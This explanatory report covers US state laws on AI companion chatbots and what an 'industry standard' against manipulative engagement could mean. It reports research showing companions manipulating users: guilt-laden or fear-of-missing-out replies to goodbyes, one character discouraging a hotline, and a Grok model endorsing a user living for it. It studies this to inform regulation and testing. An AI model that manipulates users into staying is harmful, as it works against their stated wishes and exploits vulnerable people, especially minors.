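# Safeguards against manipulative engagement in AI companions: what "industry standard" means and who sets it

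## What are AI companions, manipulative engagement and an "industry standard"?

An AI companion is a chatbot that sustains a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. People use companions for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika, are built for this. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are mostly used for other purposes, but a person who confides in one every evening has something close to a companion, and much of the legal argument starts from that overlap.

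The company that makes a companion available to users is its operator, and it carries the legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), one of the first US laws on the subject, applies to whoever makes a companion platform available to a user in the state. New York's newest law also puts the burden on whoever provides the system to the user. The commentator Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a brand running a licensed model behind its own chat window therefore can't leave compliance to its vendor.

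Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), twelve states had passed companion laws by September, and most of them require some form of "reasonable measures" against manipulating minors into staying or growing dependent. The laws leave open what counts as reasonable. An obvious way to define it is by an "industry standard", but that phrase has at least four meanings, and an operator can satisfy one while failing another.

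### Where a companion ends and an assistant begins

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the companion definitions in state and federal bills into three groups, based on capability, behaviour and intent.

California's law is the model for definitions based on what a system can do. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several interactions, regardless of how the operator markets it. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, research or similar business purposes, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship.

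New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, defines companions by their behaviour. According to *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, by the lawyer Mitrani, a system counts as a companion if it retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Definitions based on intent follow the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, which covers a product if the developer designed or marketed it to simulate an emotional relationship.

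Suppose a student uses a general assistant for coursework and, most nights, tells it about her day. The assistant stores what she wrote and will discuss a quarrel with her sister for as long as she likes, but it never brings up her feelings unprompted. California's definition probably covers the assistant, since it can meet social needs and she doesn't use it only for an excluded purpose. New York's 2025 definition probably doesn't, because the assistant shows only two of the three behaviours the definition requires. Whether the GUARD Act covers it would depend on design documents and advertising.

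The exclusions are unclear too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a customer-support bot may also answer general questions, and that many bills don't specify when such a bot stops being a customer-service tool. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Broadband & Video Association, a trade group, called the state's definition too broad and asked legislators to adopt New York's.

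On October 28, 2026, New York's governor signed a second, broader law, S9051B, which bans a list of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A customer-service or research tool is exempt only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This law covers the student's assistant, which New York's 2025 law did not. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier print of the bill, objected that it covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping bots that pose none of the harms of a companion. The memo describes the breadth fairly. The argument for a broad definition is that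 a teenager can grow attached to a homework helper, and that a test based on marketing would let an operator avoid the law by rewriting its advertisements.

Regulators can also avoid picking a single test. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, deals with services "designed to simulate emotional companionship", a phrase that bears on two exemptions in Colorado's chatbot law. The department proposes to weigh mostly visible features, in effect inferring a service's purpose from the product itself: whether users can give the chatbot a name, avatar or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether the operator's training and deployment promoted flattery and constant validation or failed to address them.

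### What makes engagement manipulative

Manipulative engagement is design or output that keeps a user talking or returning by playing on their emotions or habits, against their intentions or interests. The conflict with the user's intentions or interests matters most in this definition, because nearly every product is built in the hope that people will come back.

Ordinary appeal is the easiest thing to distinguish from manipulative engagement. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, a law firm's warning about SB 243, describes a hypothetical hotel concierge bot that guests like so much they keep chatting and perhaps book a longer stay. The hotel profits from the extra conversation, but the guests want it too, and nothing in the exchange makes it harder for them to stop.

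Persuasion gives the user reasons she can weigh. Suppose a learner tells a language-practice bot that she is done for the night, and it replies that her test is on Friday and ten more minutes would cover the verbs she missed. The reply is meant to keep her practicing, but she can check the claim and still decide that sleep matters more.

Warmth is harder to classify because it does act on emotion. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The Forum worried that this could count as either encouragement or prohibited flattery under New York's new law. Under the definition of manipulative engagement, it is only warmth, because it doesn't pressure the child to stay. If the chatbot added "and nobody else would understand, so don't go yet", it would be using the praise to keep the child in the conversation.

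The clearest cases of manipulation occur when a user tries to leave. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* summarises research from Harvard Business School, which found that companion chatbots often answer a goodbye by suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, or carry on as though she had not said it. A goodbye states the user's intention, so a reply that plays on guilt works against what she has said she wants, whereas in the middle of a conversation an observer has to infer whether another hour of talk serves her.

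AI companions can also drive engagement by building habits. A variable reward arrives at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine's does, and the unpredictability reinforces repeated use. Colorado's law restricts "points or similar rewards" of this kind for minors, and the Colorado Department of Law would count leaderboards, badges and login streaks as rewards. These rewards can work without emotional language, because a user may keep sending messages in case the next one earns a badge.

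The definition covers manipulative messages even if no employee wrote or intended them. For example, a model that a company has tuned to lengthen sessions may respond to goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages because such messages kept users talking. The definition also separates manipulation from emotional dependence, which is one of its possible results. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other people. It can develop in a lonely person whose companion never sent a manipulative message, and users who do receive such messages may simply ignore them.

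Groups disagree about where to draw the boundary. The advocacy group Public Citizen has drafted model legislation with a category of "companionship nudging", which includes any reminder or prompt to return for emotional support. That would cover a notification reading "I'm here if you want to talk", which some users would welcome and which fits the definition of manipulation only if it works against them. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, advises legislators not to "perpetuate the 'addiction' narrative" or to scapegoat sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about how much engagement people are entitled to enjoy without the state questioning their choices.

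### Four things "industry standard" can mean

Colorado's August draft illustrates each meaning, sometimes only a few rules apart, though it is not the latest text. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) responds to an interim draft of October 6, in which some rules have new numbers.

"Industry standard" can mean **what most companies do**, which lawyers call industry custom. Rule 7.5 of the August draft concerns the identity checks a business runs before it hands over personal data, and it treats methods "consistent with prevailing industry standards" as likely to be enough. In the department's example, a business that uses two-factor authentication has probably complied if most similarly placed businesses use it too. Companies set this kind of standard through their own practices, without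 meeting to agree on it, and it changes whenever enough of them change their products. Anyone who relies on custom has to settle which companies are comparable and then find out what they do. Relying on custom is fairly harmless for identity checks, since businesses have their own reasons to keep impostors out. It is riskier for engagement, because the companies whose conduct would set the benchmark may earn more when users stay longer.

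"Industry standard" can mean a consensus standard, which is a written specification adopted by a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, or IEEE, an engineers' association. Committees of specialists draft it, often with members from the affected companies. Rule 3.2 refers operators to the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines as an example of "generally recognized industry standards" for making notices readable to people with disabilities. Rule 9.2 lists ISO/IEC 27566, a framework for age assurance (estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor), among the methods it accepts. A consensus standard is useful because an auditor can check a product against it. However, it is voluntary until a law, regulator or contract makes it binding, and it covers only what its drafters chose to address.

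"Industry standard" can mean **what a regulator has approved or imposed**. A legislature, an agency or an attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) sets the requirements. New York's S9051B lists forbidden features and lets the attorney general add more by regulation. Colorado's Rule 11.4 sets out what the department would look for in an operator's safeguards against emotional dependence. A rule that binds every operator in a market soon describes how that market works, so a company has some basis for citing it as the industry standard, though the name is odd for a requirement the industry may have opposed.

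**The best feasible protection** is the strongest safeguard that current technology allows, even if no competitor has adopted it. Rule 11.3, on sexual content, comes close to this benchmark. The department would consider whether commercially available technology could substantially reduce the risk, whether another safeguard would do if the preferred one is unavailable, and whether technical progress justifies revisiting earlier conclusions. The alternatives it lists include not deploying the service. Under this meaning of "industry standard", engineers and outside researchers supply the evidence, but a regulator or court ultimately decides what was feasible. Matching its rivals does little to help a company if all of them ignored a cheap fix.

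### One goodnight message, four verdicts

A 15-year-old types "goodnight" after talking to an AI companion for an hour. The companion replies that it will be so lonely without her and begs her to stay a little longer.

The message may well meet a standard based on industry custom. If most companion apps answer farewells like this, the operator has done what comparable companies do, and the Harvard finding that such tactics are common would help its case. The outcome depends on which products are compared. An operator would want to be compared with other romance and friendship apps. A regulator might reply that general-purpose assistants serve the same teenagers and should be counted too. If most of those assistants simply wish the user goodnight, the message would no longer match what most products do.

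The consensus standards that Colorado's draft names don't address the message, so it passes under them. An operator could comply fully with ISO/IEC 27566, establish that the girl is 15, and still send the plea, because that framework deals with age, not with how a chatbot says goodbye. Voluntary standards for chatbots are coming from at least three groups, according to Tobey and colleagues: Common Sense Media, the Partnership on AI and the Better Business Bureau. If one of these standards came to include a clause on farewells, an operator that sent the message would break a commitment only if it had promised to follow that standard.

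With rules that regulators or legislatures impose, the verdict changes at the state line. The California Legislature put no duty on engagement tactics into SB 243. For a user whom the operator knows to be a minor, the law requires a disclosure that she is talking to AI, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content. A begging farewell breaches none of these. It nearly did: an earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required "reasonable steps" to stop a companion from encouraging increased engagement. (A later California law, SB 1119, does call for reasonable measures against harmful chatbot behaviour, Brinsa notes, along with risk assessments and independent audits.)

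In New York, the same message appears to violate S9051B once the law takes effect, which LaCasse dates to January 1, 2027, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The banned features include outputs suggesting that the system experiences human emotions, and the law firm Fox Rothschild also lists outputs framed as "emotional appeals". A reply that pleads loneliness fits both descriptions. The definition covers behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so one message might be enough, although Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers liability for a single unexpected output uncertain.

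Rule 11.4 of Colorado's draft describes the message almost exactly when it refers to "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress to encourage continued engagement". But the rule is about the operator's precautions. The department would consider whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios with minors, monitored the service, checked that protections still worked after model updates, and promptly fixed any problems it found. An operator could argue that one bad reply got past reasonable measures if it had a good record on all of this, but it would have little defence if it had never tested how its companion responds to a farewell.

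The message fails most clearly when judged against the best feasible protection. Any system able to write the plea could write a harmless alternative ("Goodnight, sleep well"). With existing techniques, an operator can run thousands of simulated farewells from teenage accounts before each release, flag the replies that express loneliness or guilt, and retrain the model or block such replies before they reach a user. An operator can fairly respond that the output of generative models varies, so even a very good safeguard will let an occasional plea through. The argument is then about how often such messages occur and how quickly the operator acts when they do, rather than about the one message.

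### Where the phrase appears, and what the statutes use instead

The phrase "industry standard" is rare in the legal texts on companion engagement and does not appear in SB 243. The terms that Tobey and colleagues draw from the twelve state laws are "reasonable measures", "commercially reasonable" and, for users in crisis, phrases such as Oregon's "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon's phrase takes its benchmark from medicine, which has an established body of practice.

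Colorado's August draft uses the phrase "industry standard" for the accessibility of notices, identity checks, and the accuracy of age estimates, which must be "in line with industry standard rates". The phrase does not appear in Rule 11, which covers rewards, sexual content and emotional dependence. The closest wording is in Rule 11.3, where one factor for sexual content is whether comparable safeguards are "already used elsewhere in the industry". Rule 11.4's list for emotional dependence has no such factor. That list is open-ended, so an operator could still cite its competitors' practice, but the draft gives it no particular credit for doing so. ITIF urges policymakers to encourage "industry best practices for self-regulation", a non-binding policy proposal.

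An operator that invokes an industry standard on engagement is usually arguing about what some other legal term requires, most often "reasonable measures". That term means a duty to take precautions that a regulator or court later judges adequate. Custom, a written standard or proof of a feasible alternative may each serve as evidence in that judgment, but none of them is the duty itself. How much weight custom deserves is a long-standing question in negligence law.

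A "commercially reasonable" test explicitly includes cost. For age checks, under Colorado's Rule 9.2, the department would consider an operator's size and financial resources alongside the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques. For human review of automated decisions, Rule 7.7 weighs the company's capacity and the marginal cost against how large and how reversible the harm is, and puts the burden of proof on the company. A five-person start-up and a company with a hundred million users could therefore have different obligations under the same wording.

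An industry standard can be part of this test in more than one way. Under Rule 7.5, a business that uses the prevailing method of checking identity has probably acted in a commercially reasonable way. Rule 9.2 makes the industry's usual accuracy rate a minimum, and meeting it is one of nine conditions, along with protecting privacy and revising an age estimate when new signals appear. Colorado's statute also lets operators use "generally accepted" methods of estimating age, and the department lists the ISO framework under that term.

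The difference in wording could matter for the goodnight message. If the duty were to take commercially reasonable measures, a small operator could argue that testing every model update with simulated teenagers was too expensive. Colorado requires operators to take reasonable measures on emotional dependence, and Rule 11.4 does not list size or cost among its factors.

Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reported that some parents distrust this kind of language and complain that "reasonable measures" leaves the decision to the technology companies. The draft rules partly address this complaint, since the department would judge the measures by its own list. Connecticut's legislature relies less on anyone's view of adequate effort. It forbids operators to offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of"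 certain harmful interactions. Under this kind of test, an operator gains little by showing that its rivals' chatbots are capable of the same interactions.

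## How often do companions manipulate users, and can it be measured?

Whether an operator's measures are reasonable depends partly on how common manipulation is, how much harm it does, and whether a test can catch it before users see it. The best figures are on how companions respond when users say goodbye. In an audit of six companion apps, five answered 37% of farewells with emotional manipulation and the sixth never did. The evidence of lasting harm is more limited and comes almost entirely from adults. Benchmarks can rank chatbots fairly consistently, but the failure rates they produce depend heavily on who or what does the grading.

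### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

The audit is the Harvard research that American Action Forum summarised, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversation logs for 60 farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "gtg". Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the other two sets. The share could exceed half in long conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

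The researchers audited six widely used apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, although the abstract describes "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a fresh account or conversation each time so that earlier chats could not affect the result. Two of the researchers coded every reply, and they almost always agreed.

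PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its 200 replies. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31% with it.

These counts weaken the argument from industry custom, because an operator could show that its rivals' companions sometimes plead with users to stay but would struggle to show that they usually do. The tactic closest to the goodnight plea is what the researchers call emotional neglect, in which the companion implies that the user is hurting it by leaving. It appeared in 21% of the manipulative replies, or 79 of the 1,000 farewells across the five apps (about 8%). In four of the six apps, most goodbyes got a reply with no manipulation.

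Flourish is good evidence that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. It is less clear that every operator could do the same, because Flourish offers one supportive companion, while Character.ai hosts millions of user-created characters. Some of the pressure may come from a character's author, and some users may want a possessive character. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions, tuning for engagement, or neither.

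### What the tactics did to adults

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a user's goodbye and a fictional app's reply, then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

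| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds stayed (average) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
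| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. A sixth tactic, carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.)

The much-quoted finding of "up to 14 times" more engagement comes from the fear-of-missing-out row. Participants in that condition sent 3.37 more messages than the control group, whose average was 0.23. The ratio is large because almost nobody keeps writing after a neutral farewell. They stayed in the conversation a little under a minute and a half longer than the control group.

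The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when they got the reply. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that people stayed just long enough to tell the bot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

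Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared a 5-minute chat with a 15-minute one. The fear-of-missing-out line worked equally well after both, so the tactic works without an established relationship.

The cruder tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out line had none of these effects. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. His own data qualify this slightly, since participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't hold it against the company.

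Customers' displeasure might therefore push operators from pleading towards teasing, which keeps people in the chat longer. Rules could have the same effect. Colorado's draft describes the problem as expressions of loneliness or guilt, and a ban on those would cover the goodnight plea but might not cover "I want to say one more thing".

In these experiments, paid adult participants each had one short conversation with an unfamiliar bot. The experiments did not measure how such replies affect someone who hears them every night for a year, or whether the extra minute does any harm.

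Companions may also manipulate users at points other than the goodbye. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. When one man told his companion that he felt better, which could have ended the conversation, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a user called the message that appeared during account deletion "so weirdly manipulative". These accounts don't show how often such behavior occurs, and follow-up questions are harder to judge than replies to a goodbye because attentive friends ask them too.

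### Dependence and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, is the most detailed trial of dependence. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive or "problematic" use, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

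People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The coefficients on daily time were small: 0.10 for dependence on a five-point scale, 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale, and −0.05 for socialising on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers did not assign people to light or heavy use, so the study can't establish which came first, and lonely people may just talk to chatbots more.

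In the randomised comparisons in the March 2025 version of the paper, people with the engaging voice talked longest, at about six minutes a day against four for text. Yet at equal usage they were less dependent than the text group, although the advantage of voice faded among heavy users. This doesn't support a simple rule that warmer design increases dependence.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain these changes. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and 72% had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with one.

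*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did include a comparison without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

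Research on sustained use is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Legislators worry about this displacement, but people who are already withdrawing from others may also be the ones who keep using a companion.

A few weeks of light use seems to have little effect on the average adult, while heavy users are on average worse off. Both findings could be explained by companions harming a vulnerable minority or by unhappy people seeking companions out. The studies so far can't show which explanation is right, and a regulator would need better evidence to claim that a particular design caused dependence.

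### When people stay because it helps

Operators can reasonably reply that people may keep talking because the conversation does them good, and there is evidence for this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes an earlier study led by De Freitas in which companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, largely because users felt heard. Some Replika users have told researchers that the chatbot stopped their suicidal thoughts. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding along with a published response that adds important caveats.

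The objection holds against any safeguard that measures harm by time spent with a companion. By that measure, a widower who talks for two hours and sleeps better afterwards would be harmed more than a teenager whom a companion guilt-trips for 90 seconds.

It is a much weaker defense of what companions do when users say goodbye. If the extra engagement reflected benefit, people should have enjoyed it more. After a 15-minute chat, participants who got the fear-of-missing-out line were more curious about what came next than those who got a neutral farewell (68 against 52 out of 100), but they did not expect to enjoy it more (57 against 58).

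User satisfaction also doesn't show whether a companion is manipulative. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a typology of companion users that includes "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but also more problematic use. An operator could cite these users' satisfaction and a regulator could cite their dependence, and both would be accurate. A safeguard that requires only that the companion respect a user's stated wish to stop avoids this dispute.

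### The missing evidence on minors

Most companion laws are meant to protect minors, but we can learn very little about minors from the trials described here. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a question for future research. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance, recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and never use memory "to manufacture exclusivity or dependency". This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence of what happens when companions don't follow it.

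De Freitas and colleagues think teenagers may be more susceptible to manipulation than adults, but the size of any difference is unknown. It may stay unknown for some time, because an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign 14-year-olds to a manipulative companion. Auditing how companions treat simulated teenagers is easier and doesn't expose any child to the replies.

### How a benchmark scores a chatbot

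A benchmark is a fixed set of test conversations with a rule for scoring the replies. Several now cover social behaviour. DarkBench tests for "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer users towards the company's interest, and HumaneBench scores models against a stated set of principles. Both rely largely on invented prompts. INTIMA uses 368 single messages covering 31 companionship behaviours, and each reply is classed as reinforcing companionship, keeping a boundary or neutral. According to Singh and colleagues, reinforcing replies were the most common in the models INTIMA's developers tested.

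*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from messages that people actually typed and covers recent models.

1. **The rules.** With advice from psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies, the researchers wrote a code of conduct for chatbots. It forbids, for example, inventing a human life story, unprompted flattery and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation, invite return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult can override the defaults, for instance by requesting role-play.
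2. **The prompts.** The researchers filtered 1.4 million English opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and kept 322 that tended to draw out violations. AI models rewrote other messages to produce 647 more. Each of the 969 prompts comes with the rules that it might tempt a chatbot to break, which makes 3,147 checks in all.
3. **The reply.** The chatbot under test receives the message alone, without any instructions from an operator, and answers once.
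4. **The judge.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the reply alongside one rule and decides whether the reply breaks it. The score is the share of checks that the chatbot fails.

In response to one emotional message, Claude Sonnet 4 presented itself as the one person who understood the user's work, which the judge would count as a failure. Grok 4.7 replied that it doesn't experience things as a person would.

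Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of checks. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. All three came out in September 2026. Grok 3, released in February 2025, failed 67.3%, so Grok's failure rate fell a great deal in 19 months. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored higher than Grok 4.7 on a broad index of intelligence, so general ability didn't determine the ranking.

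The engagement-hook results show that measurements can depend on the judge and the wording of the prompt. Two human annotators agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply contained a hook, which suggests that people can identify hooks consistently, though the sample was only 20 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the humans 82.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4, tested as an alternative judge, agreed with them only 57.5% of the time. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased prompts without changing their meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. A single screenshot, whether alarming or reassuring, is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot behaves that way.

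A high failure rate on this benchmark is also not a measure of harm. The code reflects value judgements, some of them informed by lawyers who represent families suing chatbot companies, and Huang and colleagues say that a single violation does not necessarily hurt anyone.

### What a usable safeguard test would need

None of the benchmarks described here measures whether a companion would let the 15-year-old from the earlier example say goodnight, but together they contain most of the parts a regulator would need for such a test.

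The test would have to run on the finished app. EUDAIMONIA tests models on their own, while a companion app adds a persona, memory and notifications, any of which could change how it responds to a goodbye. The Harvard audit did test apps, but with only four exchanges before each farewell.

Many failures appear late in a conversation, so a one-message test would miss them. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten models played companions to simulated users who tried to provoke bad behaviour. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 84% began with a safe reply. These rates cover 13 kinds of harm, including hate speech and self-harm, so they are not rates of manipulation. In a trial run of 36 turns by Singh and colleagues, a Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported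 the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot.

The simulated user would sometimes have to be a child. Singh and colleagues deliberately excluded minors because a reply that is acceptable to an adult may not be acceptable to a 15-year-old, and combining the two would have made their scores harder to interpret. A test for minors needs its own scoring rules. It also needs scripts that sound like teenagers, with clues to age such as homework or a bedtime, and someone would have to check them against how teenagers write. Colorado's draft already includes a question about realistic scenarios with minors.

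Operators would need to repeat the test after every model update. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than the earlier Claude Opus models that Huang and colleagues tested, but it failed to disclose that it is an AI more often than its predecessor did, by 16.3 percentage points. Some of the prompts should stay secret, or companies could train their models to pass. Huang and colleagues hold back 229 longer conversations for this reason, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still came first and second on them.

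The grading also needs human checks. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that a single score for warmth rewards flattery, and that an AI judge may favour models from its own family. Singh and colleagues gave the same 800 conversations to two AI judges, which ranked the eight chatbots almost identically but disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a user's growing attachment had made a chatbot's behaviour significantly worse. One judge put the worst chatbot's score at 7.1 times the best one's, and the other at 2.4 times.

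Automatic filters have a similar weakness. Liao and colleagues trained one specifically on companions' failures. It scored 46 out of 100 at detecting manipulation, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while general-purpose models scored between 30 and 36. An operator that promises to block manipulative replies before users see them is relying on a detector that makes many mistakes.

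Nobody has agreed on a threshold for passing, and a threshold means little unless it specifies which model is the judge. If a regulator let chatbots fail up to 20% of EUDAIMONIA's checks, GPT-6 Astra would pass with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge but fail with GPT-5.4, which graded every model more harshly.

The number of trials matters too. Flourish had no failures in 200 goodbyes, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an app that handles 100,000 teenage goodbyes a day would send 1,500 manipulative replies. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, an operator would need about 3,000 simulated goodbyes without a failure. Software can run that many cheaply, but it is harder to decide whether one in a thousand is good enough, and whether a teasing "one more thing" should count the same as a plea not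 to leave.

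## Do companies share any safeguards that could count as a standard?

An operator that appeals to industry custom has to show that comparable companies take the same precautions. Character.AI and OpenAI make a useful first comparison, because Character.AI sells companions and OpenAI sells an assistant that some teenagers treat as a companion. Both estimate users' ages, keep romantic role-play away from users they recognise as minors, suggest breaks, point people in crisis towards help and give parents some oversight. These practices are the best candidates for custom, although an operator would still have to show that Meta, Google, xAI, Replika and the smaller companion apps follow them too. None of these practices controls how a companion reacts when a user wants to stop talking.

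Character.AI and OpenAI address manipulative engagement differently. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, which removes the opportunity to manipulate them through it. OpenAI lets teenagers keep chatting and has a rule against encouraging emotional dependence, but an independent test found that ChatGPT still talks to them like a friend.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

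Character.AI used to describe its platform as safe for users aged 13 and over, and it added protections one at a time. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a notification that appears after an hour and asks whether the user wants to continue, and more prominent reminders that the character is not a real person. The company also added a pop-up link to a suicide prevention line. These measures had gaps. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that in late 2024 reporters found many characters devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged a reporter from contacting a hotline.

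In October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit each week. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is an unusual reason because most safeguards are designed to prevent particular bad replies, while Character.AI was conceding that the conversation itself might be the problem. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users.

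Minors kept access to the rest of the platform, where they can still make videos, stories and streams with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The main replacement, Stories, lets them direct a fictional plot by making choices, and TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes it as an effort to keep teenagers on the site. A story can use cliffhangers, as television does, but it has no companion telling a teenager that it will be lonely without her. Adults' companions did not change, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about those broader harms at the time.

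There is little evidence on whether Character.ai became safer. When Kentucky's attorney general released a fuller version of a lawsuit describing conversations from 2025, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour it described and could not. The platform may have improved, but one reporter's attempts can't rule out a failure that happens once in a few hundred conversations.

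Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company had also settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers earlier that year, so the timing alone doesn't show that the ban was unaffordable, though other operators may cite the bankruptcy as proof that it was.

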